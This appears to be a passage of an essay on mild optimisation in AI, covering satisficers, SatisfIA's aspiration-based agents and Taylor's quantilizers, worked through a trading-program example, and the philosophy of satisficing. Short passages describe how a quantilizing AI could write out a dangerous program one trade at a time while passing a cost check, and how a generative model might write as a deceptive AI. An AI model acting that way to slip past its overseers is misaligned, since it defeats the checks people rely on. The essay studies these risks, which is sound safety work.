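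If the program is a stopping satisficer and examines plans in random order, each of the 101 acceptable plans is equally likely to come up first, so it takes the harmful plan about 1% of the time. It examines about ten plans on average instead of 1,000. But its expected damage is about $9.9 million per decision, and after counting profits the firm loses about $8.5 million on average. By comparison, the firm loses $950 million with a maximiser and $450,500 by copying its traders.

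If the program examines plans from the highest projection down, it reaches the harmful one first. That plan passes, so the program takes it every time, as a maximiser would. If the program works from the lowest projection up, it reaches the harmless $900,000 plan first and never takes the harmful one.

The threshold is the same in all three cases, but the chance of disaster is 1%, 100% or zero. Any safety comes from the search order, which the threshold does not determine. Programmers often sort a list by score before going through it, so a search from the top is a realistic case.

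Changing the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because the harmful plan has the highest projected profit and any threshold that excludes it also excludes every other plan. With random search, lowering the threshold to $500,000 admits 501 plans and cuts the chance of harm to about 0.2%, while raising it to $999,000 leaves only two plans and raises the chance to 50%. A higher threshold increases the risk because it removes harmless plans and keeps the harmful one.

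The capped maximiser may do even worse. Suppose its utility rises with profit up to $900,000 and then stays flat. If the projections are certain, all 101 plans are tied and the choice depends on how the program breaks ties. But if actual profits vary somewhat around the projections, a plan projected to make $950,000 might fall short of $900,000 in a bad week. The harmful plan would reach $900,000 even if it made only a fiftieth of its projected profit. It is the most reliable way to reach the cap, so the capped maximiser chooses it every time.

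### Aiming for a value instead of a minimum

All three kinds of satisficer treat a very high score as at least as good as a moderate one. SatisfIA, a project that Jobst Heitzig leads at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, has tried to design agents without this feature. It gives its agents goals called "aspirations", which are ranges that certain quantities should fall into. For example, a system that manages the climate might have to keep global warming between zero and two degrees without reducing global GDP. It would fail if warming were below zero degrees, just as it would if warming were above two.

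In the simplest version, the agent has to make the *expected* value of some quantity equal a set number. *Aspiration-based designs 2 formal framework basic algorithm* shows how, with the example of a household robot that goes shopping for apples. Suppose its aspiration is 2.5 apples, which makes sense as an average over many trips. It can walk to the market and buy either three or six apples. It can take public transport, which gets it there before closing time only two times out of three. Or it can stay at home and get none. The robot then does the following:

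1. It works out the range of expected results that each action makes possible. This is 3 to 6 apples for walking, 2 to 4 for public transport, and 0 for staying at home.
2. For each action, it finds the value in that range closest to its aspiration. These values are 3, 2.5 and 0.
3. It picks one action whose value is at or below the aspiration, and one whose value is at or above it. The basic algorithm doesn't specify how.
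4. It chooses between the two at random, with odds that make the average come out right. If e is the aspiration and the two values are e₋ and e₊, it takes the higher action with probability (e − e₋) / (e₊ − e₋). If it picked staying at home and walking, it walks with probability 2.5/3, or five times in six.
5. After acting, it sets a new aspiration for the next decision, at the same relative position in the new range as before.

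If the robot walks, its value of 3 is at the bottom of the range for walking, so it also aims for the bottom of the range at the market and buys three apples. Five-sixths of 3 is 2.5. If it had taken public transport, its aspiration of 2.5 would have been a quarter of the way from 2 to 4. At the market it would then aim for a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75, and two-thirds of 3.75 is also 2.5.

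If the agent's model of the world is correct and the aspiration is achievable, the expected result always equals the aspiration. The proof works backwards from the final step, showing that neither the random choice nor the rescaling changes the expected result.

However, the guarantee covers only the average, and an agent can get the right average in terrible ways. It could first toss a weighted coin, then maximise on heads and minimise on tails. In the same post's example, an agent tasked with restoring the pre-industrial climate might then cause either an ice age or a runaway greenhouse effect. The basic algorithm allows more moderate actions, but somebody still has to make the agent choose them in step 3.

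### Does it help the trading program?

Suppose the firm gives its program an aspiration of $950,000. In step 3, the program draws one plan at random from those that project $950,000 or less, and another from those that project $950,000 or more. The higher group has 51 plans, including the harmful one. If the program draws the harmful plan, it can take that plan only rarely, because the projected $50 million raises the average so much. Overall, it takes the harmful plan about once in 5,300 decisions. Expected damage is about $187,000, so the firm makes about $763,000 on average. This is much better than random satisficing, and better than copying the traders.

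The search order also matters less. In the worst case, the program always pairs the harmful plan with the plan that earns $1,000. It then takes the harmful plan 1.9% of the time, because taking it more often would push the average above $950,000. This still causes many crashes, but a satisficer that searches from the top causes one every time.

This protection depends on the harmful plan having an extreme score. If that plan had projected $950,000 instead of $50 million, the program could choose it every time and still meet its aspiration exactly. SatisfIA argues that aspirations deal with Goodhart's law and satisficing doesn't, because an agent with an aspiration is no longer trying to push a measure up. That seems right for errors that produce suspiciously high scores but wrong for harms that can accompany any score, since an aspiration about profit contains no more information about damage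 than a profit target does.

### Choosing among acceptable actions

The researchers' idea is that an agent with an achievable aspiration usually has many ways to fulfil it, and can use that freedom to choose a safe one. They don't claim that an aspiration is enough by itself. The difficulty is defining "safe" without knowing what might go wrong.

Two simple criteria for moderate behaviour failed in a small example by SatisfIA. An agent has a week to collect fourteen apples and can harvest at most six a day. When the researchers had it keep its aspiration as close as possible to the middle of what was still achievable, it harvested the maximum on each of the first two days. They then had it keep each day's change in its stock small. It did nothing for four days and had to rush at the end. Under both criteria, the agent looked only one step ahead, so it didn't take account of what it would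 have to do later.

The researchers now favour criteria that look further ahead. They also warn against strictly minimising any safety score, because the score may be wrong, just as a profit score may be. They would rather the agent chose at random, with a higher probability for actions that look safer.

Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, extended the method to several quantities at once. A shopper could, for example, ask for ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, at no more than one euro each. The agent never combines these quantities into a single score. For a task with d quantities, it finds d + 1 simple policies whose expected results surround an acceptable point, and steers between them. Dima and colleagues prove that the agent will fulfil any achievable aspiration of this kind,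 and show that the computation at each decision grows only moderately with d. They couldn't prove how long it takes to find the d + 1 policies, but in simulations the number of attempts grew roughly in proportion to d.

They also compare their agents with satisficers. If the acceptable range runs from some minimum up to the highest achievable value, the agent starts out as a satisficer. But the algorithm tends to narrow the range as the agent goes along, and the top of the new range can be below the maximum. The agent may therefore avoid maximising in situations where an ordinary satisficer could still maximise.

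For safety, Dima and colleagues suggest measuring how much disorder the agent could cause from a given state if it malfunctioned, or how far it departs from what a human would normally do. They don't test whether these measures prevent harm. They also suggest that choosing at random among adequate actions is itself a safeguard, because a random action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way. That depends on how rare harmful actions are among the adequate ones. In the trading example with a $900,000 threshold, harmful plans are ten times as common among the acceptable plans as among all 1,000.

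The guarantees also depend on an accurate model of the world, which the agent would have to learn in practice. *Aspiration-based Q-Learning* describes agents that learn to meet an aspiration by trial and error, with promising but preliminary results on simple choice problems. The SatisfIA team switched to agents that plan with a given model after having trouble with the learning algorithms. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) returns to giving the AI system an objective, which is to increase people's ability to achieve their own goals, but the system maximises this only softly.

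## How quantilization works

A satisficer's safety depends on which acceptable plan it happens to find first. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer instead picks a plan at random, with probabilities based on a trusted source. This allowed Taylor to prove a limit on the agent's expected hidden damage that holds even if nobody knows which plans are harmful.

### The definition

A quantilizer has a base distribution γ, which gives the probability that the trusted source would pick each action. It also has a utility function U, which scores the actions, and a fraction q, above zero and at most one, which sets how selective it is. To make a decision, it does the following:

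1. It ranks the actions by expected utility.
2. It goes down the ranking from the top, adding up the base probabilities, until the total reaches q.
3. It picks one of the actions it has passed at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

The base probabilities of those actions add up to q, so dividing each by q makes them add up to 1. The quantilizer therefore chooses each of them with probability

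Q(a) = γ(a) / q

and never chooses anything else. If the firm's trading program uses q = 10%, it keeps the top 100 of its 1,000 plans. These are the harmful plan and the 99 harmless plans that project between $901,000 and $999,000. Each had a 0.1% chance under the traders' odds and now has a 1% chance.

Sometimes an action falls only partly within the top q of the base distribution. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) defines the cutoff as M, the lowest score that an action drawn from the base distribution exceeds with probability q or less. Actions that score above M get their full γ(a)/q, and actions that score exactly M share the remaining probability. At q = 10%, M is $900,000 and no probability remains. At q = 10.05%, the $900,000 plan would get half of its γ(a)/q.

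The fraction q is a share of probability, not of the number of options. Someone could list the harmful plan 1,000 times, with trivial differences in timing. If the program counted plans, the top tenth of its list would now consist entirely of harmful ones. But the traders are no more likely than before to propose the harmful plan in any form, so the variants together still have a base probability of 0.1%, and a 10% quantilizer still picks one of them only 1% of the time.

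MIRI calls quantilization a formalization of satisficing, and the two can coincide. A satisficer that draws plans from the traders' odds and takes the first one projecting at least $900,000 behaves exactly like a quantilizer with q = 10.1%, since 101 of the 1,000 plans pass. Their behavior differs when the pool of plans changes. In a bad year, the harmful plan might be the only one that still projects $900,000. The satisficer would keep searching until it found that plan. The 10% quantilizer would accept any of the top 100 plans, however poor, and would pick the harmful one 1% of the time, as before.

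### Why the expected cost has a limit

Let c(a) be the hidden cost of an action, meaning any harm that U leaves out. Nobody needs to know what c is, as long as it is never negative. A quantilizer never chooses an action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does, so

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ (γ(a)/q) c(a) = (1/q) × E_γ[c]

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and E_γ[c] is the expected cost of copying the trusted source. A 10% quantilizer's expected cost is at most 10 times its source's, and a 1% quantilizer's is at most 100 times its source's.

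Copying the firm's traders causes expected damage of $1 million per decision, so the limit is $10 million at q = 10% and $100 million at q = 1%. The program reaches both limits exactly because the harmful plan has the highest score, so the program always keeps it, and its probability rises by the full factor of 1/q.

This is a poor result for the firm. The table shows the average profit minus damage per decision. The last column shows what that average would be if the traders proposed the harmful plan only once in a million decisions and spread the rest of their choices evenly over the harmless plans.

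| q | Chance of the harmful plan | Expected damage | Average result | Average result if the traders' odds of the harmful plan are one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | $1 million | −$450,500 | $499,000 |
| 10% | 1% | $10 million | −$8.6 million | $940,000 |
| 1% | 10% | $100 million | −$94 million | $899,000 |
| 0.1% | 100% | $1 billion | −$950 million | $48,000 |

With the original traders, any move away from copying them lowers the firm's average result, because the firm can gain at most about $500,000 per decision from better harmless plans, while the expected damage starts at $1 million and rises from there. With the safer traders, quantilizing nearly doubles the average result, and the best q is about 4%. The 10% quantilizer does better than copying the traders only if they propose the harmful plan less than about once in 19,000 decisions. So the guarantee is useful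 only if the base distribution is already very safe.

The condition that costs are never negative also matters more than it may seem to. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, extends Taylor's guarantee to cases where actions can have hidden benefits as well as hidden costs. If the hidden benefit of an action can be as large as b, and the base distribution's hidden effects average out to a loss of no more than k, then the quantilizer's expected hidden loss can be as large as

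k/q + b × (1 − q)/q

Suppose the hidden effects of some traders' plans average zero. Nine-tenths of the plans each do $1 million of hidden good, and the most profitable tenth each do $9 million of hidden harm. Copying these traders is harmless on average, but a 10% quantilizer draws only from the most profitable tenth, so it does $9 million of hidden harm each time. If hidden benefits have no limit, neither does the harm a quantilizer can do, and Carey proves that pure imitation is then the only strategy with any guarantee.

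Taylor suggested that ordinary human actions may have enormous good and bad consequences through long chains of cause and effect, and that these may roughly cancel out. If so, a quantilizer could keep most of the bad consequences and lose the good ones.

### The best rule with this guarantee

Other rules could meet the same limit on cost, for instance by copying the traders most of the time and occasionally doing something else. Taylor's optimality theorem shows that none of them gets more expected utility. Let P be any way of choosing an action at random. Among all P that satisfy

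E_P[c] ≤ (1/q) × E_γ[c] for every cost function c ≥ 0

the q-quantilizer has the highest expected utility.

The proof is short. The condition has to hold for every possible cost function, including one that charges for a single action and nothing else. For that cost function, the condition reduces to P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q. The same argument works for each action in turn, so no action's probability can be more than 1/q times its base probability. Within those caps, the way to get the most utility is to give the best action as much probability as its cap allows, then the second best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. That is exactly what a quantilizer does. (Taylor also derives the rule by imagining a maximiser whose hidden costs an adversary chooses.)

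The theorem rules out some plausible alternatives, such as a program that maximises a weighted sum of projected profit and similarity to what a trader would do. Such a program settles on one action and takes it every time, so it can multiply that action's base probability enormously. In the trading example, the traders are equally likely to propose any of the plans, so every plan gets the same similarity score and the program picks the harmful one. Carey points out that this kind of mixture can incur unlimited losses when the range of actions is continuous.

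The designer could also cut off the top of the ranking. If the program discarded the top 1% of plans and drew from the next 10%, it would never pick the harmful plan, and it would make $940,500 on average. This is far better than the quantilizer's result, but it doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that the designer knows nothing about where the hidden costs are. Discarding the top 1% makes sense only if the designer has some reason to distrust extremely high scores. If the harmful plan had been projected to make $950,000, the trimmed rule would have picked it 1% of the time, just as the quantilizer would.

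The theorem applies when the designer has a base distribution, can rank actions by U, and knows nothing about the hidden cost except that it is never negative and is tolerably low on average under the base distribution. A designer who knows more can sometimes do better. The theorem also doesn't determine which q to use, because that depends on the average cost under the base distribution and how much utility the designer can gain by being selective.

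### From imitation to maximising

At q = 1, the quantilizer keeps every action at its original probability. It therefore imitates the trusted source, and its utility function does not affect its behavior. The trading program would behave the same way if someone replaced projected profit with projected loss.

As q approaches zero, the quantilizer keeps only the highest-scoring action and becomes a maximiser, except that it can only choose actions that have some probability under the base distribution. An ordinary maximiser would favour a plan to make $10 billion by hacking the stock exchange. A quantilizer won't choose that plan at any value of q if no trader would ever propose it, but if a trader might propose it once in a billion decisions, a quantilizer could choose it when q is small enough.

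Between these extremes, q limits unusually good actions as strictly as unusually bad ones. If the traders would take an action with probability p, the quantilizer takes it with probability at most p/q. For example, if they would use a brilliant, harmless strategy once in a million decisions, a 1% quantilizer will use it at most once in 10,000. Adam Jermyn (2022) argues in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* that an AI system that does what a random good person would do is very unlikely to take over the world, but for the same reason is also very unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry.

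### Many decisions in a row

If a trading program quantilizes each day's decision separately, the probability of a particular series of actions, relative to the base distribution, can grow by a factor of 1/q every day. After n days, the program's expected cost is at most (1/q)^n times that of the base distribution.

For example, suppose the traders sell heavily on one day in ten, chosen at random, and heavy selling always has the highest projected profit. One day of this does no harm, but ten in a row cause a crash. The traders would sell heavily on all ten days in only one ten-day period out of 10 billion. A program that quantilizes each day at q = 10% sells heavily every day, so it is certain to cause the crash, even though each of its daily decisions is one the traders often make.

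The program could instead quantilize whole policies, each of which specifies what to do at every step. It would rank complete ten-day policies by total projected profit and draw once from the top 10%. The chance of a crash would then be at most ten times its probability under the base distribution, or one in a billion.

Quantilizing several choices together limits expected harm more tightly than quantilizing each one separately, but it also gives up utility. In an example of Taylor's, an agent names two numbers between 0 and 1 and earns their sum, and the base distribution makes all numbers equally likely. With q = 12.5%, an agent that quantilizes each choice separately names two numbers of at least 0.875 and earns 1.875 on average. An agent that quantilizes the pair draws from all pairs that add up to at least 1.5 and earns about 1.67 on average. If only pairs with both numbers above 0.875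 cause harm, the first agent's expected harm is 64 times that of the base distribution, and the second agent's is 8 times.

The sacrifice grows with the number of steps, because good and bad days average out and the best tenth of years are not much better than an ordinary year. With only the harmless plans in the pool, quantilizing each day at 10% makes about $950,000 a day, while quantilizing a whole 250-day year at 10% makes about $530,000 a day, hardly more than the $500,000 from copying the traders. The firm could recover the profit with a smaller q. But policies that stay in the top tenth every day for even ten days make up one ten-billionth of the base distribution, so a q small enough to pick them out brings back the original limit of 10 billion times the base cost.

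If each day's damage depends only on what the program does that day, and the damage adds up across days, then quantilizing every day at 10% causes at most ten times the traders' total damage, however many days the program runs. These assumptions can fail, as in the example of the crash after ten days of selling.

Taylor gives a more extreme case, in which an AI system buys or sells one share every minute and the base distribution makes both equally likely. Another computer happens to record the trades as ones and zeros, and after a million minutes it runs the result as a program. The AI could spell out a dangerous program this way without making any trade more than twice as likely as under the base distribution. If costs are assumed to add up across trades, its behaviour would therefore look only twice as costly as random trading. Taylor notes that separate quantilization wouldn't produce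 such a sequence, but an agent that did would still pass as acceptable under this assumption.

In *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, Vanessa Kosoy (2018) extends quantilization to problems with many steps. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model in which an agent's action in each state determines its reward and the probability of each possible next state. Kosoy replaces the unknown cost of an action with an unknown penalty in the reward, and finds the best policy as a whole. An algorithm can compute this policy in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows only moderately with the size of the problem, so this kind of quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than maximising. The method generalises the case where the costs of separate decisions add up. It could therefore account for ten days of heavy selling only if the model's states recorded earlier sales.

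### Drawing N options and keeping the best

Best-of-N sampling is a simple approximation of a quantilizer. The agent draws N options from the base distribution, scores them, and takes the one with the highest score. This requires only a source of samples and a way to score them, so it avoids the complete list of actions and probabilities that a quantilizer seems to need, which is impossible to write down for anything as varied as human plans. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than something practical to build.

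The expected harm from best-of-N is at most N times that of the base distribution, the same limit as for a quantilizer with q = 1/N. This is because best-of-N can choose an action only if it appears among the N draws, and the chance of that is at most N times the action's base probability.

If the trading program draws ten plans and keeps the best, it chooses the harmful plan whenever that plan turns up, which happens 0.996% of the time. Expected damage is $9.96 million, almost the same as for the 10% quantilizer. But the harmless plans it chooses make only about $909,000 on average, compared with $950,000 for the quantilizer. About 35% of the time, none of the ten draws comes from the top tenth, so the program has to choose a worse plan. Drawing 1,000 plans and picking one at random from the best 100 approximates the quantilizer more closely, but it requires scoring 100 times as many plans.

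Jermyn objects that even the simple version requires too much computing for what it achieves. Selecting the best of 100 samples takes 100 times as much work as drawing one, and it narrows the possibilities by a factor of 100, or between six and seven halvings. Halving them 20 times would take about a million samples per decision. Jermyn suspects that developers could get more capability for the same money by training a bigger model for longer.

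One way to reduce this computation is to do the selecting in advance. Carey took recordings of people playing simple computer games, ranked them by score, and trained neural networks to imitate only the best ones. The trained networks can act without drawing and comparing many samples. However, they only approximate the top part of the base distribution, and Taylor's guarantee doesn't cover their copying errors.

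### Where the base distribution comes from

People are the usual choice for the trusted source, because we have long experience of what they do. If a firm's traders have made hundreds of thousands of decisions without causing a crash, that is good evidence that the expected harm from copying them is low. But the traders can't propose thousands of plans for every decision, so the program needs a model of them from which it can sample plans.

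Jermyn suggests using a generative model, which produces new text resembling its training text. Developers could train one on human writing, ask it to continue a description of how a good person would carry out some task, and treat its answers as draws from the base distribution. This is easy with existing language models, but it is harder to be sure that the answers are safe. The model might continue the text as someone who only *believes* he is good. Asking for a good and extremely capable person would produce better plans, but capable people can also do more harm. Jermyn imagines a biologist whose very beneficial technology happens to make engineered pandemics more likely.

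Selecting hard among the answers makes this worse, because the highest-scoring plans may come from parts of the distribution that nobody has looked at. With enough samples, the model might write as a deceptive AI system pretending to be a brilliant biologist. One reply to Jermyn's post argues that the factor of 1/q is a fairly minor problem in practice, and that the bigger danger is a training distribution that was unsafe from the start. But the two problems compound, since the quantilizer can multiply any danger in the distribution by 1/q.

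Small errors in the model can also matter a great deal. If real traders would propose the harmful plan once in a million decisions but the model proposes it once in a thousand, the model's expected damage is 1,000 times theirs. The model could still match the traders' odds almost perfectly on every other plan, so a test of its average accuracy would barely detect the error. Taylor's limit would still hold, but as a multiple of the model's expected damage rather than the traders'.

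The firm could test the model by sampling plans from it and having experts check them for hidden harm. To use a 10% quantilizer, the firm needs harmful plans to be rarer than one in 19,000. It would have to check about 57,000 plans and find none harmful to be 95% confident of that. The experts would also have to be able to recognise harmful plans. If they could do that reliably and cheaply, the firm could have them check the maximiser's top-ranked plan instead.

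A model can also be too accurate to be useful. With enough detail about a trader and her circumstances, it might predict with near certainty which plan she would propose today. The base distribution would then put almost all its probability on that plan, and a quantilizer would have little to select from. One solution is to vary the circumstances slightly, such as the order in which the trader sees her options or what she was thinking about just beforehand, and collect the resulting plans. This seems reasonable when the variations are irrelevant to the decision. But varying something relevant, such as market prices, may produce plans that are bad at today's prices.

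## The argument that mild procedures are indirect ways of serving a goal

There is a good case for calling satisficing and quantilization oblique. Kay's description of oblique decision-making would fit a satisficer, and anyone who adopts either procedure because maximising goes badly is serving a goal by not trying to maximise it. But satisficers and quantilizers both rank plans by the stated goal, so neither looks much like Mill's happy person, whose mind is on something other than happiness.

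### Kay, Simon and Lindblom

In *Think oblique*, Kay says that problem solvers can't evaluate every alternative, so they "make successive choices from a narrow range of options". Simon's house seller similarly judges one offer at a time and never sees most of the offers he might have had.

Kay (2001) made the connection himself in *Peak performance*, just after Simon's death. He borrows Simon's analogy of a walker who has to reach the highest point in England. Without a map she would have to survey the whole country, because even on top of Scafell Pike she couldn't know that nowhere else was higher. A company looking for the highest possible profit is worse off, because its landscape keeps changing and, if it did reach the summit, it would find its competitors there too. Kay concludes that nobody can carry out an instruction to maximise profits, and that it would be self-defeating if anybody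 could. Getting to the top of *a* hill is much easier, because the walker only has to keep going uphill until she can't. Kay thinks companies do this, and says it is what Simon called satisficing.

It differs slightly from what Simon described. The house seller stops when an offer reaches a threshold, but the walker has no threshold, so she passes any number of satisfactory spots and may still finish on a molehill. Kay also describes companies as choosing the best of a very limited range of options, which is maximising over a short list. His example is British Telecommunications, which paid absurd prices for mobile phone licences because it had no real option of dropping out. Kay later says that oblique approaches often involve steps backwards, but the walker never takes one.

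Kay's book on obliquity draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who published "The Science of Muddling Through" in 1959. Lindblom contrasted a "root" method, which evaluates all the options against defined objectives, with a "branch" method, which builds out from the current situation in small steps. He thought people could use the root method only on very simple problems. Kay treats the root method as direct and the branch method as oblique, and claims that Picasso, Warren Buffett and Walmart's founder Sam Walton all muddled through in Lindblom's sense.

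For the article's fiftieth anniversary, Kay recalled that the business strategist Igor Ansoff had reprinted it mainly to poke fun at people who followed its advice. Ansoff gave his highest praise to the conglomerate Litton Industries and compared the slow-moving French glassmaker Saint-Gobain to an old lady. Litton later fell apart, while Saint-Gobain became a successful multinational with 200,000 employees. Kay chose these two companies, like his other examples, knowing how they had turned out.

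Lindblom's small steps are probably the closest thing in Kay to a quantilizer. An official who stays near current policy and a program that draws on what traders normally do both tend to avoid options that nobody has experience of. But a quantilizer has its utility function from the start and doesn't revise it. Under Lindblom's branch method, according to the University of Utah course notes *Muddling Through*, people choose their values and analyse their policies together. An official might find out how much she cares about clean air, compared with cheap electricity, only when she has two actual policies in front of her.

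Simon's advice about how to live is closer to Kay's. According to *Herbert Simon’s satisficing life* (2011), he recommended building a life out of local choices instead of following a plan with very specific goals. His decision rule is narrower, because a house seller who lowers his threshold still judges offers by price. Simon, Kay and Lindblom agree that people shouldn't try to compare everything. Kay and Lindblom also expect people to work out what they want along the way, which neither satisficing nor quantilization requires.

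### Good enough for what?

The philosopher Michael Slote distinguishes two reasons for settling for less than the best. A review of Byron's 2004 edited volume *Satisficing and Maximizing* illustrates them with a woman who refuses chocolates after a good dinner. If she refuses because she is watching her weight or wants to get back to work, she is satisficing *instrumentally*, accepting less enjoyment now in order to do best overall. If she knows she would enjoy the chocolates and they would do her no harm of any kind, but she refuses because she has had enough, she is satisficing *intrinsically*.

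Only instrumental satisficing can be oblique, even in the broad sense, because that sense requires somebody to adopt the procedure in order to serve the goal. It also matters which goal the procedure serves. Refusing the chocolates serves the woman's health or her work, but it doesn't get her more enjoyment from chocolates.

An example with search costs shows how close instrumental satisficing can come to maximising. Suppose a woman is selling her car and offers come in one at a time. Each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for $10,000, and each costs her 0.02, or $200, in advertising and time. If she accepts the first offer above a threshold t, she gets (1 + t)/2 on average and has to look at 1/(1 − t) offers on average. Her net result is therefore

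(1 + t)/2 − 0.02/(1 − t)

With a threshold of 0.6, she sells for 0.8 on average after 2.5 offers and nets 0.75. With a threshold of 0.8, she sells for 0.9 after five offers and nets 0.8. With a threshold of 0.9, she sells for 0.95 but needs ten offers, so she nets 0.75 again.

The best threshold is 0.8. If she has an offer of 0.8, the next one has a 20% chance of being better, by 0.1 on average. Another look is therefore worth 0.02, which equals its cost. She gains on average by looking again only if her offer is below 0.8. No other rule does better, provided that she knows the odds and the offers keep coming.

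So a perfect maximiser would follow one of these threshold rules, while another rule of the same form loses 0.05. Somebody who watched the woman accept the first offer above 0.8 couldn't tell whether she had calculated that number or just thought it sounded like a decent price. Changing the cost of looking would help them find out. If each offer cost 0.08, the best threshold would fall to 0.6. A maximiser would lower her threshold, but an intrinsic satisficer would have no reason to.

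### The objection to stopping at good enough

In Byron's volume, Byron, James Dreier, Jan Narveson and David Schmidtz deny that intrinsic satisficing can be rational. They accept that people often have good reason to settle for less than the best in one part of life, but only to achieve the best overall. Schmidtz calls this satisficing locally in order to optimise globally. On his account, a real satisficer stops searching because the option in front of her is good enough, while somebody who stops because more searching would take too long is still an optimiser. The woman with the calculated threshold of 0.8 would therefore count as an optimiser.

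To test intrinsic satisficing, we need a case where choosing the best option has no downside. *We Are Optimizers* gives the example of Moe, who is selling his house and has five firm offers, each 20% higher than the one before. He can take any of them whenever he likes, and he cares only about the price. Schmidtz objects to the idea that Moe could rationally take the fourth offer, because whatever makes an option good is also a reason to choose a better one. If Moe prefers the fourth offer to the third because it is higher, he has the same reason to prefer the fifth.

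Byron makes a similar point with an example. Suppose he has a bottle of Zinfandel and a bottle of Shiraz, and he prefers the Zinfandel right now. His preference presumably takes account of all his reasons, so it is hard to see what reason he could have for opening the Shiraz. Dreier argues from decision theory's definition of utility. If an agent prefers an option, that option has the higher utility for her, so she can't rationally choose a different one and still count as satisficing.

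Slote replies by comparing rationality to morality. Most people think risking your life for a stranger is admirable but not required, and Slote thinks choosing the best option might likewise be more than rationality requires. Dreier answers that morality involves two standpoints, the saint's and the dutiful person's, whereas rationality has only one, because it concerns whatever reasons a person has.

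Slote also argues that justification depends on a person's beliefs, so that someone who believes in moderation is justified in being satisfied with modest wealth. *We Are Optimizers* objects that this would make almost any choice rational. A man going blind from overwork would be rational to carry on working if he believed that only the greatest possible wealth was enough. Satisficing doesn't seem to be about moderation anyway, since, as Schmidtz points out, somebody might find three dozen cookies satisfactory.

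In realistic examples of intrinsic satisficing, the better option often turns out to have a hidden drawback. The philosopher Greenspan describes staying on the Italian Riviera when she could have gone to Rome, where she would have been happier. *We Are Optimizers* assigns the Riviera 10 points a day and Rome 12, with seven days left. If the journey takes a day and the hassle subtracts 2 points, Rome comes to 6 × 12 − 2 = 70, the same as staying. The example uses invented numbers, but it shows how easily ordinary trouble can account for her choice.

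The strongest remaining defence of satisficing applies when nobody can say which option is best. Schmidtz accepts that some choices have no global optimum, perhaps because the options are good in ways too different to rank. Choosing any satisfactory option then seems reasonable. Kay would probably welcome this argument, because he often says that people's objectives are incommensurable (they have no common measure). But the chooser in such a case isn't passing up anything better. The defence also doesn't apply to a quantilizer, which gives every plan a single score and can identify the highest-ranked one.

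The critics seem right about Moe, but their argument depends on a ranking that includes everything that matters. They stipulate this in their examples, where Moe cares only about price and Byron's preference takes in all his reasons. The trading program's ranking, however, leaves out damage. By Schmidtz's reasoning, if $999,000 is better than $901,000 because it is more profit, the harmful plan's $50 million is better still. That would be true only if the firm wanted nothing but profit. So the firm has good reason to want a program that sometimes passes over its highest-ranked plan, even though Moe has no reason to pass over his highest offer.

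### The designer and the machine

Suppose the woman with the car has to go abroad and asks her brother to sell it. She works out the best threshold and tells him to accept the first offer above 0.8. He doesn't know what the advertising costs or how she arrived at the number. He accepts 0.83 only because it is good enough, whereas she chose the rule because it gets her the most money. The sale is intrinsic satisficing (or close to it) from his point of view and instrumental satisficing from hers.

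The designer of a satisficing program is like the sister, and the program is like the brother. She only has to think that a program that settles for good enough will get her better results, not that settling is rational in itself. So the objections to intrinsic satisficing don't count against building a satisficer, although they may bear on what the satisficer itself has reason to do.

The same applies to quantilization. With the safer traders, who would propose the harmful plan only once in a million decisions, the best q is about 4%. A firm that knew the odds and chose q on that basis would be working out which setting serves its goal best, as the sister did when she chose 0.8.

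Parfit discusses a similar case, in which a consequentialist, who judges acts by their outcomes, brings about better outcomes by simply keeping her promises. As with Kate and her books, the theory itself justifies a different procedure. The firm's goal likewise gives it a reason to install a program that doesn't maximise.

This argument works for the broad sense of obliquity, because the firm adopts the procedure to serve its goal better. It doesn't matter that the program has no information about the firm's reasons, because the firm is the one pursuing the goal.

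The argument fails for the narrow sense of indirect pursuit. When Parfit's consequentialist decides whether to return a book, she considers whether she promised to return it, not what would happen if she kept it. Her decision procedure has a different target from her criterion. The quantilizer, however, still ranks plans by projected profit, so it puts a plan projecting $950,000 above one projecting $901,000, as a maximiser would.

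Projected profit was never quite the firm's goal, but replacing the maximiser with a quantilizer didn't make the two any more different.

A better reason to call quantilization oblique in the narrow sense is that it also uses the traders' odds, which have nothing to do with profit. At q = 100%, the label seems to fit because the program imitates the traders' habits instead of pursuing the stated goal. But at any lower q, it also needs the profit ranking to determine which plans are eligible. So a quantilizer is partly like an agent that follows a rule, while a satisficer that takes any plan above $900,000 uses only profit to judge plans.

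Parfit's case differs in another way. The consequentialist who keeps her promises still cares about outcomes, so she can notice if the habit starts to do harm and reconsider it. The trading program has no access to the firm's real goal, so the firm has to notice if quantilizing begins to serve that goal badly.

### Does the broad sense exclude enough?

Kay uses the word "obliquity" very freely. His essay introducing it includes the Germans who got past the Maginot Line by going round it, and General Wolfe's soldiers, who took Quebec by climbing cliffs that its defenders had left unprepared. But a general who compares several routes and takes the one most likely to win is still maximising, even if that route isn't the obvious one. The broad sense of obliquity excludes him, which counts in its favour.

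It also leaves out Moe, since taking the fourth offer doesn't serve any goal of his, and a firm that installs a quantilizer only because a competitor has one. The firm's case is a little odd, because two firms could run identical programs while only one firm pursued its goal obliquely. In the broad sense, then, obliquity depends partly on why somebody adopted a procedure, so we can't always detect it by examining the procedure.

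The bigger difficulty is deciding what counts as trying to maximise. If working out the best threshold counts, then neither the woman selling her car nor the firm that calculates q = 4% is oblique. *We Are Optimizers* goes further and counts people as optimisers if they choose the best of the options they arbitrarily found good enough to consider. By that standard, hardly anybody is oblique. But if trying to maximise requires comparing every possible option, almost any sensible shortcut is oblique.

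One way out is to ignore the earlier planning and ask whether, at the moment of choice, the procedure ever passes over an option it already knows about that scores higher on the stated goal. The woman with the car never does this, because when she accepts 0.85 she has no better offer and can't expect to do better by waiting. A quantilizer does it almost every time, because it usually picks a plan below the top of its ranking. Kay's drug companies do it if they develop the compound that helps patients most while knowing that another would earn more.

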